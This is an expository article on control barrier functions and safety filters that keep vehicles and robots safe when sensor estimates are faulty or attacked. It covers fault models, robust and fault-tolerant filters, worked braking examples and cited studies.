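# Safe control under sensor faults and attacks: formal guarantees and real sensor failures

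## Barrier functions, safety filters and sensor fault models

Safe control is the part of control engineering concerned with keeping a machine, such as a car, drone, walking robot or spacecraft, out of dangerous states while it does its job. Since the mid-2010s, much of the field has used control barrier functions (CBFs), which let an engineer work out, at every instant, which commands will keep the machine safe. CBFs are attractive because a theorem guarantees this safety. But the basic theorem assumes that the controller knows the machine's exact state, and a real controller has only sensor readings. Sensors drift and break, and attackers can falsify their readings. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) mentions acoustic signals that alter the readings of a drone's motion sensor, and the hijacking of an RQ-170 drone, which observers attributed to manipulated GPS signals.

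### State, input and safe set

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. The control input, u, is whatever the controller gets to choose, such as brake force or motor torque. Most of the theory assumes dynamics of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f describes how the state changes when the input is zero and g describes how strongly the input acts on it. Engineers call such a system control-affine, because u enters only in the first power. Many vehicles and robots fit this form.

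A single function h defines the safe set as all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The system is safe if the set is forward invariant, which means that a state that starts in the set stays there for all later time. Forward invariance does not guarantee that the machine reaches its goal.

The function h should define a safe set that contains only states from which the system can stay safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but the safe set should exclude this state because the driver can no longer stop in time.

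Take a vehicle that drives at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), which comes to 40 m. With d for the gap to the obstacle, a suitable function is the gap minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/10

When the gap is 60 m, h is 20 m. When the gap is 40 m, h is zero and only full braking can prevent a collision. Below 40 m the vehicle has left the safe set, even though the collision is still a couple of seconds away. Hobbs and colleagues use the same function, doubled and with a braking limit of 1, as the test case for their algorithms.

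### The CBF condition

The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is forward invariant exactly when h does not decrease at any point of its edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the history from that theorem to the present. Nagumo's condition applies only on the edge, so a controller that used it as a rule would do nothing until the last possible instant. Requiring that h never decrease anywhere would be too strict, because the vehicle in the example could then never use up any of its spare distance, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead.

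The CBF condition lies between the two. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one permitted input u satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the input u. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition therefore lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, only slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge, where h = 0.

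Since α(0) = 0, the condition prevents h from decreasing on the edge, where h = 0, and Nagumo's theorem then implies that the state stays in the safe set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives this argument. For the common choice α(h) = λh, with λ a positive constant, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −λh, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−λt), and h never reaches zero if it starts positive. The result assumes that the gradient of h does not vanish on the edge and that the controller's output does not jump as the state changes.

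In the braking example let u be the deceleration, so that the gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate u. Then dh/dt = −v(1 − u/5), and the condition with α(h) = λh works out to

u ≥ 5(1 − λh/v)

The table gives the braking that this requires at 20 m/s, for two values of λ.

| Gap (m) | h (m) | Required braking, λ = 1 per second (m/s²) | Required braking, λ = 2 per second (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
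| 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 45 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A small λ produces early, gentle braking, and a large λ produces late, hard braking. Both are safe in theory because both reach full braking at the boundary of the safe set.

Some reasonable-looking choices of h are not valid barriers. The gap itself, h = d, fails because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the braking input. Limits on the input can also invalidate a candidate. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues began in 2016 with a headway rule that required staying at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. This gives a valid barrier if wheel force is unlimited, but in simulation the controller exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They had to build a second barrier that accounted for the force limit, much as the stopping distance does here.

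Outside the safe set, h is negative, so the right-hand side of the condition is positive and h has to rise. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues count this as a practical benefit, because the controller drives the state back if noise or modelling error pushes it out. The braking vehicle does not get this benefit, because when h is below zero the formula requires a deceleration of more than 5 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver.

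### The safety filter

A CBF tells the engineer which inputs are acceptable. It does not pick one, and usually there is already a controller with its own idea of what to do. A safety filter takes that controller's proposal, u_nom, and changes it as little as possible:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all permitted u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic quantity under linear constraints, and computers solve small ones very fast. By 2016 researchers were running controllers of this general type on walking robots and scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 updates per second. If the proposal meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. In the braking example with λ = 1, the filter does not affect a driver holding a steady 20 m/s until the gap shrinks to 60 m.

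The proof doesn't depend on how the controller proposing the actions works, so that controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. Their real-world example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16, which is related to the filter above but switches to a fixed recovery manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

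A safety filter guarantees only that the state stays in a set. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can destroy the stability of the controller it corrects and create new equilibria, some of which attract the system. A robot may then stop behind an obstacle and stay there, safe but unable to complete its task. If no permitted input meets the constraint, the filter's optimization problem has no solution, so the filter has nothing to output and the designer needs a fallback.

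### Barrier certificates and probability

Barrier certificates are older than CBFs and easy to confuse with them. A barrier certificate proves that a system whose controller is already fixed cannot get from a given set of starting states to a given set of unsafe states. The certificate is a function B that is at most zero on the starting states, positive on the unsafe states, and never increasing as the system runs. Since B starts at or below zero and never increases, it cannot become positive, so the system cannot reach the unsafe states.

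With random noise, that requirement is usually too strict, so the certificate gives a probability instead. In a common version, B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe states, and does not rise on average. If B is 0.02 at the start, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2 percent. This bound is only as reliable as the noise model, because the average is taken over the noise that the engineer assumed.

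A CBF is used to choose inputs while the system runs, and its basic theorem covers every trajectory. A probabilistic certificate is an assessment of a finished design and allows a stated fraction of failures. Some work combines features of both. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stochastic CBF, which selects inputs at run time and guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − ε, where the designer chooses ε.

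### What the filter actually sees

Every formula above contains the true state x, but a controller has only an estimate x̂, which software computes from the sensor readings. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) notes that implementing a CBF requires exact knowledge of the true state, a requirement that real applications often don't meet. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) observes that the classical filters implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings.

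In the braking example, an error in the estimated gap can make the vehicle unsafe even when the filter solves its quadratic program correctly. Suppose the true gap is 40 m and the estimate is 45 m. With λ = 1, the filter calculates a 5 m margin and allows the vehicle to brake at 3.75 m/s² when it needs 5 m/s². The true h immediately drops below zero, at a rate of 5 m/s, and after that even full braking comes too late.

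A standard way to compute the estimate is the Kalman filter, which is unrelated to safety filters. It alternates between prediction and correction. If the gap was 60 m and the vehicle moves at 20 m/s, it predicts a gap of 58 m a tenth of a second later. If the radar then reads 59 m, it moves its estimate part of the way from 58 m towards 59 m. The size of this correction depends on a weight called the gain, which is larger the more precise the sensor is compared with the prediction. With a gain of 0.3, the new estimate is 58.3 m. The original method is for linear systems. The extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear systems by making a linear approximation of the dynamics around the current estimate at each step.

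Zhang and colleagues restate a theorem that bounds the estimate's error. For any ε, there is a distance such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the estimate always stays within that distance of the true state. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the readings carry enough information to track the state, that the linear approximation is accurate near the estimate, and that no attack signal is present. The gain gives more weight to sensors that the engineer believes are less noisy, so an attacker who takes over one of these sensors has more influence on the estimate.

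Safety is harder to guarantee with cameras. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) considers a system that observes its state only through measurements such as camera images, and must learn from data how to estimate the state from them. The error in this estimate depends on the state itself and can't be written as a formula.

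### Five kinds of fault model

Any proof about a controller that uses estimates has to assume something about how wrong those estimates can be. This assumption is called the fault model, and it defines the set of sensor errors, accidental or malicious, for which the proof holds. Five kinds of fault model matter here.

The simplest fault model assumes a bounded error, meaning that the estimate is always within some distance δ of the true state, whatever the cause. For the vehicle, the estimated gap might always be within 2 m of the true one. Dean and colleagues let the bound vary with the reading, since some images may carry a larger error than others, and their measurement-robust CBF tightens the CBF condition in proportion to the bound.

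Another approach is to list fault patterns, which are subsets of sensors that may be faulty together. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, readings from the affected subset can take any value. The controller has the list but does not know which pattern has occurred, so a fault-tolerant CBF allows for all of them. Suppose the vehicle has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser range-finder), and the list has two entries, "camera" and "radar". The fault model then covers even an absurd radar reading, such as a gap of 500 m, but does not cover a lidar error of three metres, which is well beyond the lidar's normal noise.

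A fault model can also limit the number of bad sensors instead of listing which ones may fail. Tan and colleagues allow up to s of the system's sensors to deliver arbitrary values. The controller computes every state that agrees with the readings when s sensors are disregarded, then looks for an input that is safe for all of these states. Formally, the limit is equivalent to a long list, since a limit of two among eight sensors amounts to listing 28 pairs. Tan and colleagues also assume a bound on the ordinary noise of the untouched sensors, so their model combines a limit on the number of bad sensors with a limit on the size of the errors in the rest.

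Proofs about neural networks that process images usually assume a limit on how much the image changes. For example, they may assume that no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1 percent of the full range. Such a change is called a norm-bounded perturbation because its size is measured with a mathematical function called a norm. The proof then covers every image within that distance of the original. It does not cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

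Finally, the error bound may come from data. Engineers compare the perception system's output with a trusted reference on recorded drives and take, for instance, the value that 95 percent of the errors stay below. Such a bound holds with a certain probability, and only while the vehicle's surroundings resemble those in the recordings.

Neither of these assumptions implies the other. A bound on the error allows every sensor to be wrong at once, as long as the estimate stays close to the truth. A limit on the number of bad sensors allows those sensors to be wildly wrong but requires the rest to be sound. Light fog that degrades camera and lidar together may satisfy the first assumption and violate the second, while a single sensor spoofed by a false signal may do the reverse. A claim of safety under sensor faults therefore means little unless it specifies which faults it covers.

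### False theorems and unmet premises

A safety theorem is an if-then statement. For the vehicle, the theorem is roughly that if h is at least zero at the start, the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the obstacle stands still, the filter always finds a solution, and the sensor errors stay within the fault model, then the vehicle never hits the obstacle. A crash would refute the theorem only if all of these conditions held during the run, and that would mean the proof contains a mistake.

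A fault outside the model makes one of the theorem's assumptions false. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. This is correct if "invalid" means that the guarantee no longer applies, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the proof contains an error.

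In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested a CBF controller on a full-size heavy truck. The controller maintained a safe distance in simulation, but on the real truck it violated the safety condition when the vehicle ahead braked hard, because the truck's braking system did not respond as the simplified model assumed. The mismatch was in the brakes rather than the sensors, and it broke an assumption of the CBF theorem without disproving the theorem. Alan and colleagues then measured the disturbance, added it to the model and proved a new guarantee that allowed for it. The revised controller met the safety requirement both in simulation and on the truck.

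If a theorem guarantees safety with probability 0.99, a single crash is consistent with the theorem and all its premises. Only a crash rate clearly above 1 percent would show that something is wrong, and the error would then more likely be in a premise, such as a noise model that underestimates the noise, than in the theorem.

A system outside its fault model loses the theorem's guarantee, but it does not necessarily fail. The vehicle with the 5 m error may avoid a crash by luck, because the obstacle is a car that pulls away. It may also have been driving at 10 m/s, where its stopping distance is only 10 m and a 40 m gap leaves plenty of margin. If the error makes the gap look smaller than it is, the vehicle just brakes early. A demonstration in which a drone survives an attack outside its fault model does not extend the guarantee to that attack, because nobody knows how much of the result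 was due to margin and how much to luck.

Engineers can try to estimate from maintenance records or test drives how often accidental faults will fall outside the model. Such an estimate doesn't carry over to attacks, because an attacker who has read the paper knows what the model covers and has good reason to choose a fault outside it.

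## Safety under a bounded estimation error

Under the bounded-error model, the braking vehicle's measured gap is never more than 2 m off. To be safe, the filter can act as if the gap were 2 m shorter than measured. At 20 m/s the vehicle needs 40 m to stop, so the filter must command full braking by the time the measured gap is 42 m. The vehicle then stops 2 m short of the obstacle if the measurement is exact, and right at the obstacle if the measurement is 2 m too long.

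Subtracting 2 m is enough because the gap enters h directly and appears nowhere else in the condition. In most systems, an estimation error also distorts the estimates of how fast h is changing and how strongly the input acts on it. The measurement-robust CBF of Dean and colleagues accounts for all these effects.

### The measurement-robust condition

Move everything in the CBF condition to one side and call the result c:

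c(x, u) = ∇h(x) · f(x) + ∇h(x) · g(x)u + α(h(x))

An input u is acceptable at the state x if c(x, u) ≥ 0. The filter can only compute c(x̂, u), at the estimate, so the proof needs a limit on how much the two values can differ. Lipschitz constants provide it. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its argument by a distance r never changes its value by more than K × r. Let K₁ be the constant for ∇h · f, K₂ the constant for ∇h · g and K₃ the constant for α(h). If the estimate is off by at most ε, then

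c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(K₁ + K₂‖u‖ + K₃)

The measurement-robust condition requires the right-hand side to be at least zero, so the left-hand side is too. The input therefore satisfies the ordinary CBF condition at the true state, and the ordinary theorem applies.

Of the three subtracted terms, K₁ accounts for uncertainty about how h would change with no input, and K₃ for uncertainty about the remaining margin. The middle term grows with the size of the input, because a strong input does more harm if its actual effect differs from the predicted one. This term also turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder but still quick to solve.

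When only the gap is uncertain, K₁ and K₂ are zero and K₃ is λ, which gives the same 2 m subtraction as before. An uncertain speed requires a larger margin. Suppose the gap is exact, the speed estimate of 20 m/s may be off by 1 m/s, λ is 1 per second and the vehicle never exceeds 30 m/s. Then K₁ = 1, K₂ = 0.2 and K₃ = 6, and at full braking the condition subtracts 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 6 = 8. The filter therefore needs a margin of 8 m, and if the gap is below 48 m, no braking within the 5 m/s² limit satisfies the condition. This is conservative, because even in the worst case, a true speed of 21 m/s, the vehicle can stop in 44.1 m.

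About half of the excess comes from K₃, which is based on how steeply the stopping distance rises with speed at 30 m/s, although the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s. The rest comes from adding errors that actually cancel. A higher speed closes the gap faster, but it also makes braking reduce the stopping distance faster, and at full braking the two effects are equal.

### Where to collect training data

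The same inequality can run in the other direction. Instead of starting from an error bound and asking for a safe input, a designer can ask how much error each state tolerates. Dean and colleagues show that a valid measurement-robust CBF exists if the error at every safe state x stays below

½ × max{ ‖∇h · g‖ / K₂ , (∇h · f + α(h)) / (K₁ + K₃) }

The first quantity is large where the input strongly affects h, and the second is large where the system would stay safe without any input. Perception can be less accurate in either situation, but it has to be precise where the system drifts towards danger and the input has little effect. The formula assumes unlimited inputs, so it allows too much error for a vehicle with ordinary brakes.

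To connect this tolerance with training data, Dean and colleagues model the error of a learned estimator near a given state as a + σ/√N. Here N is the number of training examples from nearby states, σ reflects the noise in their labels, and a is an error that remains because nearby states are not identical. Solving for N gives

N > (σ / (tolerance − a))²

With σ = 1 and a = 0.05, a state that tolerates an error of 0.25 needs more than 25 nearby examples, and a state that tolerates 0.15 needs more than 100. Collecting the same number near every state would therefore provide too few examples where the tolerance is small or more than necessary where it is large.

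The rule relies on an error bound that holds at each state. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning analyses usually consider the average error instead. An estimator can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in the few states where the safety proof most depends on its accuracy.

### The Segway simulation

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled platform that tips over unless its controller balances it. The safe set limited a combination of pitch angle and pitch rate. They ran an ordinary CBF filter and a measurement-robust one from the same starting state.

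The first test subtracted a constant 0.2 (about 11 degrees, if the unit is radians) from the true pitch angle. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter, set to allow for an error of 0.2, kept it inside.

The second test replaced the artificial offset with learned perception. A virtual camera recorded the Segway at 15 frames per second, and a regression model estimated its position and pitch from the images. The training set had 800 images, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the labels. The Segway again violated the safety limit with the ordinary filter but not with the measurement-robust filter.

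The largest estimation error was 0.183 in the ordinary run and 0.201 in the measurement-robust run. The second is slightly above the allowance of 0.2, so the theorem did not cover the run that stayed safe. The Lipschitz constants may also be too low, because Dean and colleagues estimated them from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can be smaller than the true maximum but never larger. The training images came from an even grid of positions and angles, so the experiment did not test the rule about where to collect data. The results are good evidence that the extra terms help, but they come from only one pair of simulated runs per test.

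### Robust CBFs and the enlarged safe set

In their 2025 paper, Nanayakkara and colleagues take a different route. Their robust CBF does not need the error bound to compute an input. It requires, at the estimated state,

∇h · f + ∇h · g u + α(h) ≥ γ₁‖∇h · g‖ + γ₂‖∇h · g‖²

where the designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. The reasoning treats a wrong estimate as a wrong input. The controller applies the input that suits x̂ instead of the one that suits x. If these two inputs differ by at most D, the mistake lowers the rate of change of h by at most D‖∇h · g‖. When D is no larger than γ₁, the first extra term covers the loss and the original safe set stays invariant.

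When D is larger, the two terms together limit the damage. The uncovered loss is at most (D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so with α(h) = h the state may leave the safe set but stays where

h ≥ −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂)

This is the enlarged safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant under disturbances. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) later combined many such variants into one form, with a parameter that sets the degree of caution.

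An enlarged safe set can include states in which a collision has occurred. For example, with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.5, an estimation error that changes the braking command by up to 3 m/s² weakens the guarantee to h ≥ −2 m, assuming the brakes can meet the extra demand. The vehicle could then collide at up to 4.5 m/s. A designer can compensate by starting from a smaller safe set, but choosing its size requires the error bound that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

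Robust CBFs have two advantages over measurement-robust CBFs. With unlimited inputs, a robust CBF exists whenever an ordinary CBF does, which is not true of measurement-robust CBFs. Robust CBFs also pull the state back if it starts outside the safe set. Nanayakkara and colleagues started a one-dimensional system just outside this set. When the error exceeded a certain size, the state grew without limit under the measurement-robust controller but stayed bounded under the robust one.

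Raising γ₁ and γ₂ improves protection only up to a point, because large values make the controller react sharply to small changes in the estimate, so the same estimation error produces a larger D. Large values also make the system more conservative. In a simulated corridor, the ordinary CBF became unsafe at an error of 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, the robot was safe at that error, but it stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed its assigned path.

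Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, measured this loss of performance on a real tracked robot. The robot had to follow a winding path past two obstacles on a raised concrete platform, using a camera and a motion sensor to estimate its position. With both γ values at zero, it fell off the platform after 24 seconds. With fixed values of 1.0 and 0.2, it stayed safe but deviated from its path for 35.8 seconds. Recalculating the values during the run according to the current uncertainty also kept it safe, and cut the deviation to 16.6 seconds. A third version was less conservative away from the boundary but didn't account for the current size of the error. It was safe in simulation but violated the safety limit on the hardware.

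### When no input suits every possible state

A more direct approach looks for one input that satisfies the CBF condition at every state the system might be in. This avoids the double counting in the speed example, where the Lipschitz terms required 48 m although 44.1 m was enough. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) show how to compute such an input quickly in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*. In one of their examples, the estimate is 1 and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The measurement-robust condition has no solution, although the input u = 2 is safe for the whole range. In a second example, a simulated system with position and velocity, the measurement-robust filter had no solution once the error exceeded 0.1, while the direct method kept the system safe at every error level they tried.

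Sometimes no single input is safe for every state the system might be in. For example, a robot driving straight at a post may not know whether it is slightly left or slightly right of centre. It should steer left in the first case and right in the second, and neither command works for both. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) shows that a filter can steer a system into such a situation even while choosing a safe input at every step along the way. In the paper's simulation, with an error of up to 0.5 in each coordinate, this happened with the direct method from several starting points.

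To fix this, they add a second barrier that keeps the system in states where the input always pushes h in the same direction. In effect, the robot has to commit early to one side of the post. The second barrier may require a third, and so on, but for many mechanical systems the sequence ends after a few steps. The added barriers exclude part of the robot's original safe set. The guarantee also assumes unlimited inputs. For the braking vehicle, the direction is always known because more braking always helps, but the brakes may be too weak to keep it safe.

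*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) compared several of these filters on a one-dimensional system whose sensor is much more easily disturbed near one edge of the safe set than near the other. At a sensor disturbance of 0.1, the fixed robust CBF was equally cautious at both edges, and the self-adjusting version left the safe set at the sensitive edge. At 0.2, the measurement-robust filter could no longer find a solution. Rober and colleagues chose this example to show the strengths of their own filter, which does not use CBFs, but the theory predicts these failures.

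### The direction of the error

If a sensor overstates the gap by 10 m while the filter still allows for only 2 m, the vehicle can hit the obstacle. A filter with a very large λ does not intervene until full braking is necessary, so it brakes at a measured gap of 42 m, when the true gap is 32 m. Braking at 5 m/s² over those 32 m reduces the square of the speed from 400 to 400 − 2 × 5 × 32 = 80, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. A filter with λ = 1 starts braking gently much earlier, but it brakes as if the obstacle were 8 m farther away, and the impact speed is still about 8.6 m/s.

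If the sensor understates the gap by 10 m instead, full braking begins at a true gap of 52 m and the vehicle stops 12 m short. This error violates the 2 m assumption just as badly, but it causes no collision with the obstacle. It does make the vehicle unusable for some jobs, since a delivery van with this error could not stop 3 m from a loading bay. Needless hard braking can also cause a crash with a car behind, which h does not account for.

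A state estimate that errs towards the inside of the safe set makes the filter too permissive, while one that errs towards the outside makes it too restrictive. For the vehicle, only the limit on the first kind of error matters for safety. A robot in a corridor needs limits in both directions, because an estimate that places it too far from one wall places it too close to the other.

Researchers use this asymmetry to make their tests harder. In simulations, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues both shifted the estimate towards the inside of the safe set, so that the filter overestimated the margin. These are sensible worst-case tests, but only for shifts of the size the researchers chose.

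### Where the bound comes from

The theorems assume that the error bound holds, so the safety guarantee depends on where the bound comes from as well as on the proof. Daş and colleagues used the 95 percent confidence interval that their robot's position estimator reported. Such an interval is accurate only if the estimator's noise model is, and even then it misses the true value 5 percent of the time. Other bounds come from calibration data or from formal verification of the neural network that processes the images.

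Suppose engineers compare 10,000 gaps measured in ordinary traffic with a trusted reference, find no error above 1.8 m and set the allowance at 2 m. The measurements support that allowance in ordinary traffic, but not against an attacker who chooses the error, because none of them involved an attack. A million more measurements of the same kind would not change this. Rober and colleagues note that estimation errors under attack are typically larger than those from noise or imperfect learning.

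Choosing a larger allowance solves this problem, but the braking vehicle must then travel more slowly. In the table, the vehicle first detects an obstacle at a measured gap of 60 m. The last column gives the highest speed from which it can still stop with the full allowance to spare, √(10 × (60 − allowance)).

| Allowance (m) | Measured gap at full braking from 20 m/s (m) | Impact speed if the sensor overstates the gap by 10 m (m/s) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) |
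|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10.0 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 42 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| 5 | 45 | 7.1 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 20.0 |

Raising the error allowance from 2 m to 10 m lowers the top speed by less than 2 m/s, which many operators would accept. But with a 10 m allowance, the vehicle stops 10 m short of every obstacle even when its sensor is accurate, which is a nuisance in a queue and rules out parking. At 40 m the speed limit falls to 14.1 m/s, and at 60 m the vehicle cannot move at all. These restrictions apply on every trip, whether or not anyone attacks the vehicle.

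A larger allowance therefore works well against errors that have a physical limit, such as those from a misaligned radar or a camera that loses accuracy in the rain. It can also work alongside a detector that rejects implausible readings, provided that the allowance covers the largest error the detector lets pass. An attacker who can choose any error can exceed whatever allowance the designer picks. With an allowance of 2 m, overstating the gap by 42 m is enough to make the vehicle hit the obstacle at its full 20 m/s. If an attack removes the obstacle from the sensor data altogether, there is no measured gap to subtract an allowance from.

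## Safety under a listed set of compromised sensors

Fault-tolerant CBFs allow sensor errors of any size, as long as all the faulty sensors belong to one of m fault patterns the designer has listed. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (Clark, Li and Zhang, 2020) introduced them for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are computer-controlled physical machines.

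### One filter for each pattern

Suppose the braking vehicle has three identical range sensors, A, B and C, and the three listed patterns are A alone, B alone and C alone. The true gap is 50 m, and an attacker makes C read 60 m. Clark and colleagues run one Kalman filter per pattern, each ignoring the sensors in that pattern. For simplicity, assume each filter averages the readings it uses. Ignoring A or B gives 55 m, and ignoring C gives the correct 50 m.

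The controller cannot tell which estimate is correct, so it looks for an input that is safe for all three. Each estimate x̂ᵢ contributes one constraint:

∇h(x̂ᵢ) · (f(x̂ᵢ) + g(x̂ᵢ)u) + nᵢ − kᵢδᵢ ≥ −(h(x̂ᵢ) − h̄ᵢ)

This is the CBF condition with three additions. The distance δᵢ is the error that filter i may have even when all its sensors are sound, and h̄ᵢ is the largest value that h takes within δᵢ of the edge of the safe set. If the gap may be 2 m off, h̄ᵢ is 2 m, and it is subtracted as in the bounded-error model. The term kᵢδᵢ accounts for how fast an error of that size can move the estimate through the filter's corrections. The term nᵢ is the average effect of sensor noise when h is curved.

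The shortest estimated gap requires the most braking, so the vehicle brakes for 50 m however large C's false reading is. If the attacker raises that reading to 500 m, the two contaminated estimates rise to 275 m, but the shortest estimate is still 50 m.

### Resolving conflicts between estimates

Sometimes no permitted input satisfies every constraint. If C reads 20 m, the estimates are 35, 35 and 50 m. At 20 m/s the vehicle needs 40 m to stop, so the brakes cannot satisfy the constraints from the 35 m estimates. To decide which constraints to drop, Clark and colleagues run an additional filter for each pair of patterns, which ignores the sensors of both. The controller then follows three steps:

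1. Look for an input that satisfies the constraints from all m filters. (The 2020 version skips estimates that are far from the edge of the safe set.)
2. If there is none, find every two estimates that differ by more than a threshold θ. Compare both with the filter that ignores both patterns, and drop any estimate more than θ/2 away from it.
3. If there is still no input, drop the estimates that fit their own sensor readings worst, until an input exists.

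Suppose θ is 4 m. The estimate that ignores A is 35 m and the one that ignores C is 50 m. They differ by more than θ, so the controller compares both with the estimate from B alone. That estimate is 50 m, so the controller drops the 35 m estimate. The same comparison for B and C removes the 35 m estimate that ignores B, leaving the correct estimate of 50 m.

This works in general if the filters are accurate enough. When C is the faulty sensor, every filter that ignores C uses only sound readings, so the correct estimate lies within θ/2 of each pair filter that also ignores C, and Step 2 never removes it. Any estimate more than θ from the correct one must be more than θ/2 from the pair filter, so the controller drops it.

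### The theorem and its conditions

Clark and colleagues state that the system stays in the safe set for all time with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever listed pattern occurs. The theorem has these conditions:

- The state starts inside the safe set, and the system is controllable, which means that suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other.
- A single listed pattern contains all the faulty sensors, and no two patterns on the list share a sensor.
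- The state remains uniformly detectable after removing the sensors of any two patterns.
- The ordinary noise is small enough, and the dynamics near the estimate close enough to linear, for the Kalman filters to work.
- With probability at least 1 − ε, the filter that ignores the faulty sensors always stays within δᵢ of the true state and within θ/2 of the pair filters that also ignore them.
- Whenever several estimates near the edge agree to within θ, one input raises h at all of them.

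Detectability is the most demanding condition for the hardware. Roughly, some correction based on the remaining readings must make every estimation error shrink. Two range sensors with the patterns "A alone" and "B alone" fail this condition, because removing the sensors in both patterns leaves none. In that case, Clark and colleagues let the pair filter predict the state from the dynamics alone, but for a vehicle, an error in the predicted gap never shrinks by itself. Tolerating one bad range sensor requires at least three sensors.

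A pattern can contain several sensors. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Li and Clark, 2022) gives the example of a car with two inertial navigation systems, a satellite receiver and a lidar. The three patterns listed are the first inertial system, the second inertial system, and the satellite receiver together with the lidar. Removing the sensors in any two patterns leaves at least one source of position. Whether one inertial system is enough depends on how the designer models it, because a real one calculates position by adding up accelerations and its error grows with time.

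Whether the last condition can be met depends on the shape of the safe set. If the dynamics are linear and the set's boundary is flat, an input that raises h at one estimate raises it at all of them. If the safe set is an ellipse, two estimates near opposite edges may need opposite inputs. Clark and colleagues show that one input works for all the estimates if θ is small enough compared with the ellipse and the inputs can push the state in every direction. Otherwise, they add a flat constraint that removes part of the safe set.

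None of this accounts for limits on the input. The proof takes an input that raises h at every estimate and scales it up until it satisfies all the constraints. The 2022 paper also extends the method to functions such as the gap d, whose rate of change does not contain the braking input. It replaces h = d with h₁ = dh/dt + h, which is d − v for the vehicle. The condition on h₁ is then u ≥ 2v − d. At 20 m/s, this requires no braking until the gap is 40 m, and it requires 5 m/s² when the gap is 35 m. A vehicle with unlimited brakes never hits the obstacle, but one limited to 5 m/s² needs the full 40 m to stop, so it reaches full braking too late.

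The proof also requires the same pattern to apply throughout the run. Niu, Li and Clark (2022) use the same set of filters in *Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis to Satisfy Temporal Logic Constraints under Sensor Faults* for tasks such as visiting several places in order, and they state the assumption that the attacker cannot change targets once the attack has started. Suppose an attacker falsifies A for a minute and then switches to C. The filter that ignores A now receives false readings from C, and the estimate from the filter that ignores C is still affected by the minute of false readings from A. Until that estimate recovers, every filter may be wrong, even though only one sensor is compromised at a time.

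### An error in the probability claim

The claim of safety for all time is wrong even when every condition on the sensors holds. Its proof follows the one in Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), which claimed that a version of the CBF condition for noisy systems keeps a system safe forever with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted that result with a short counterexample.

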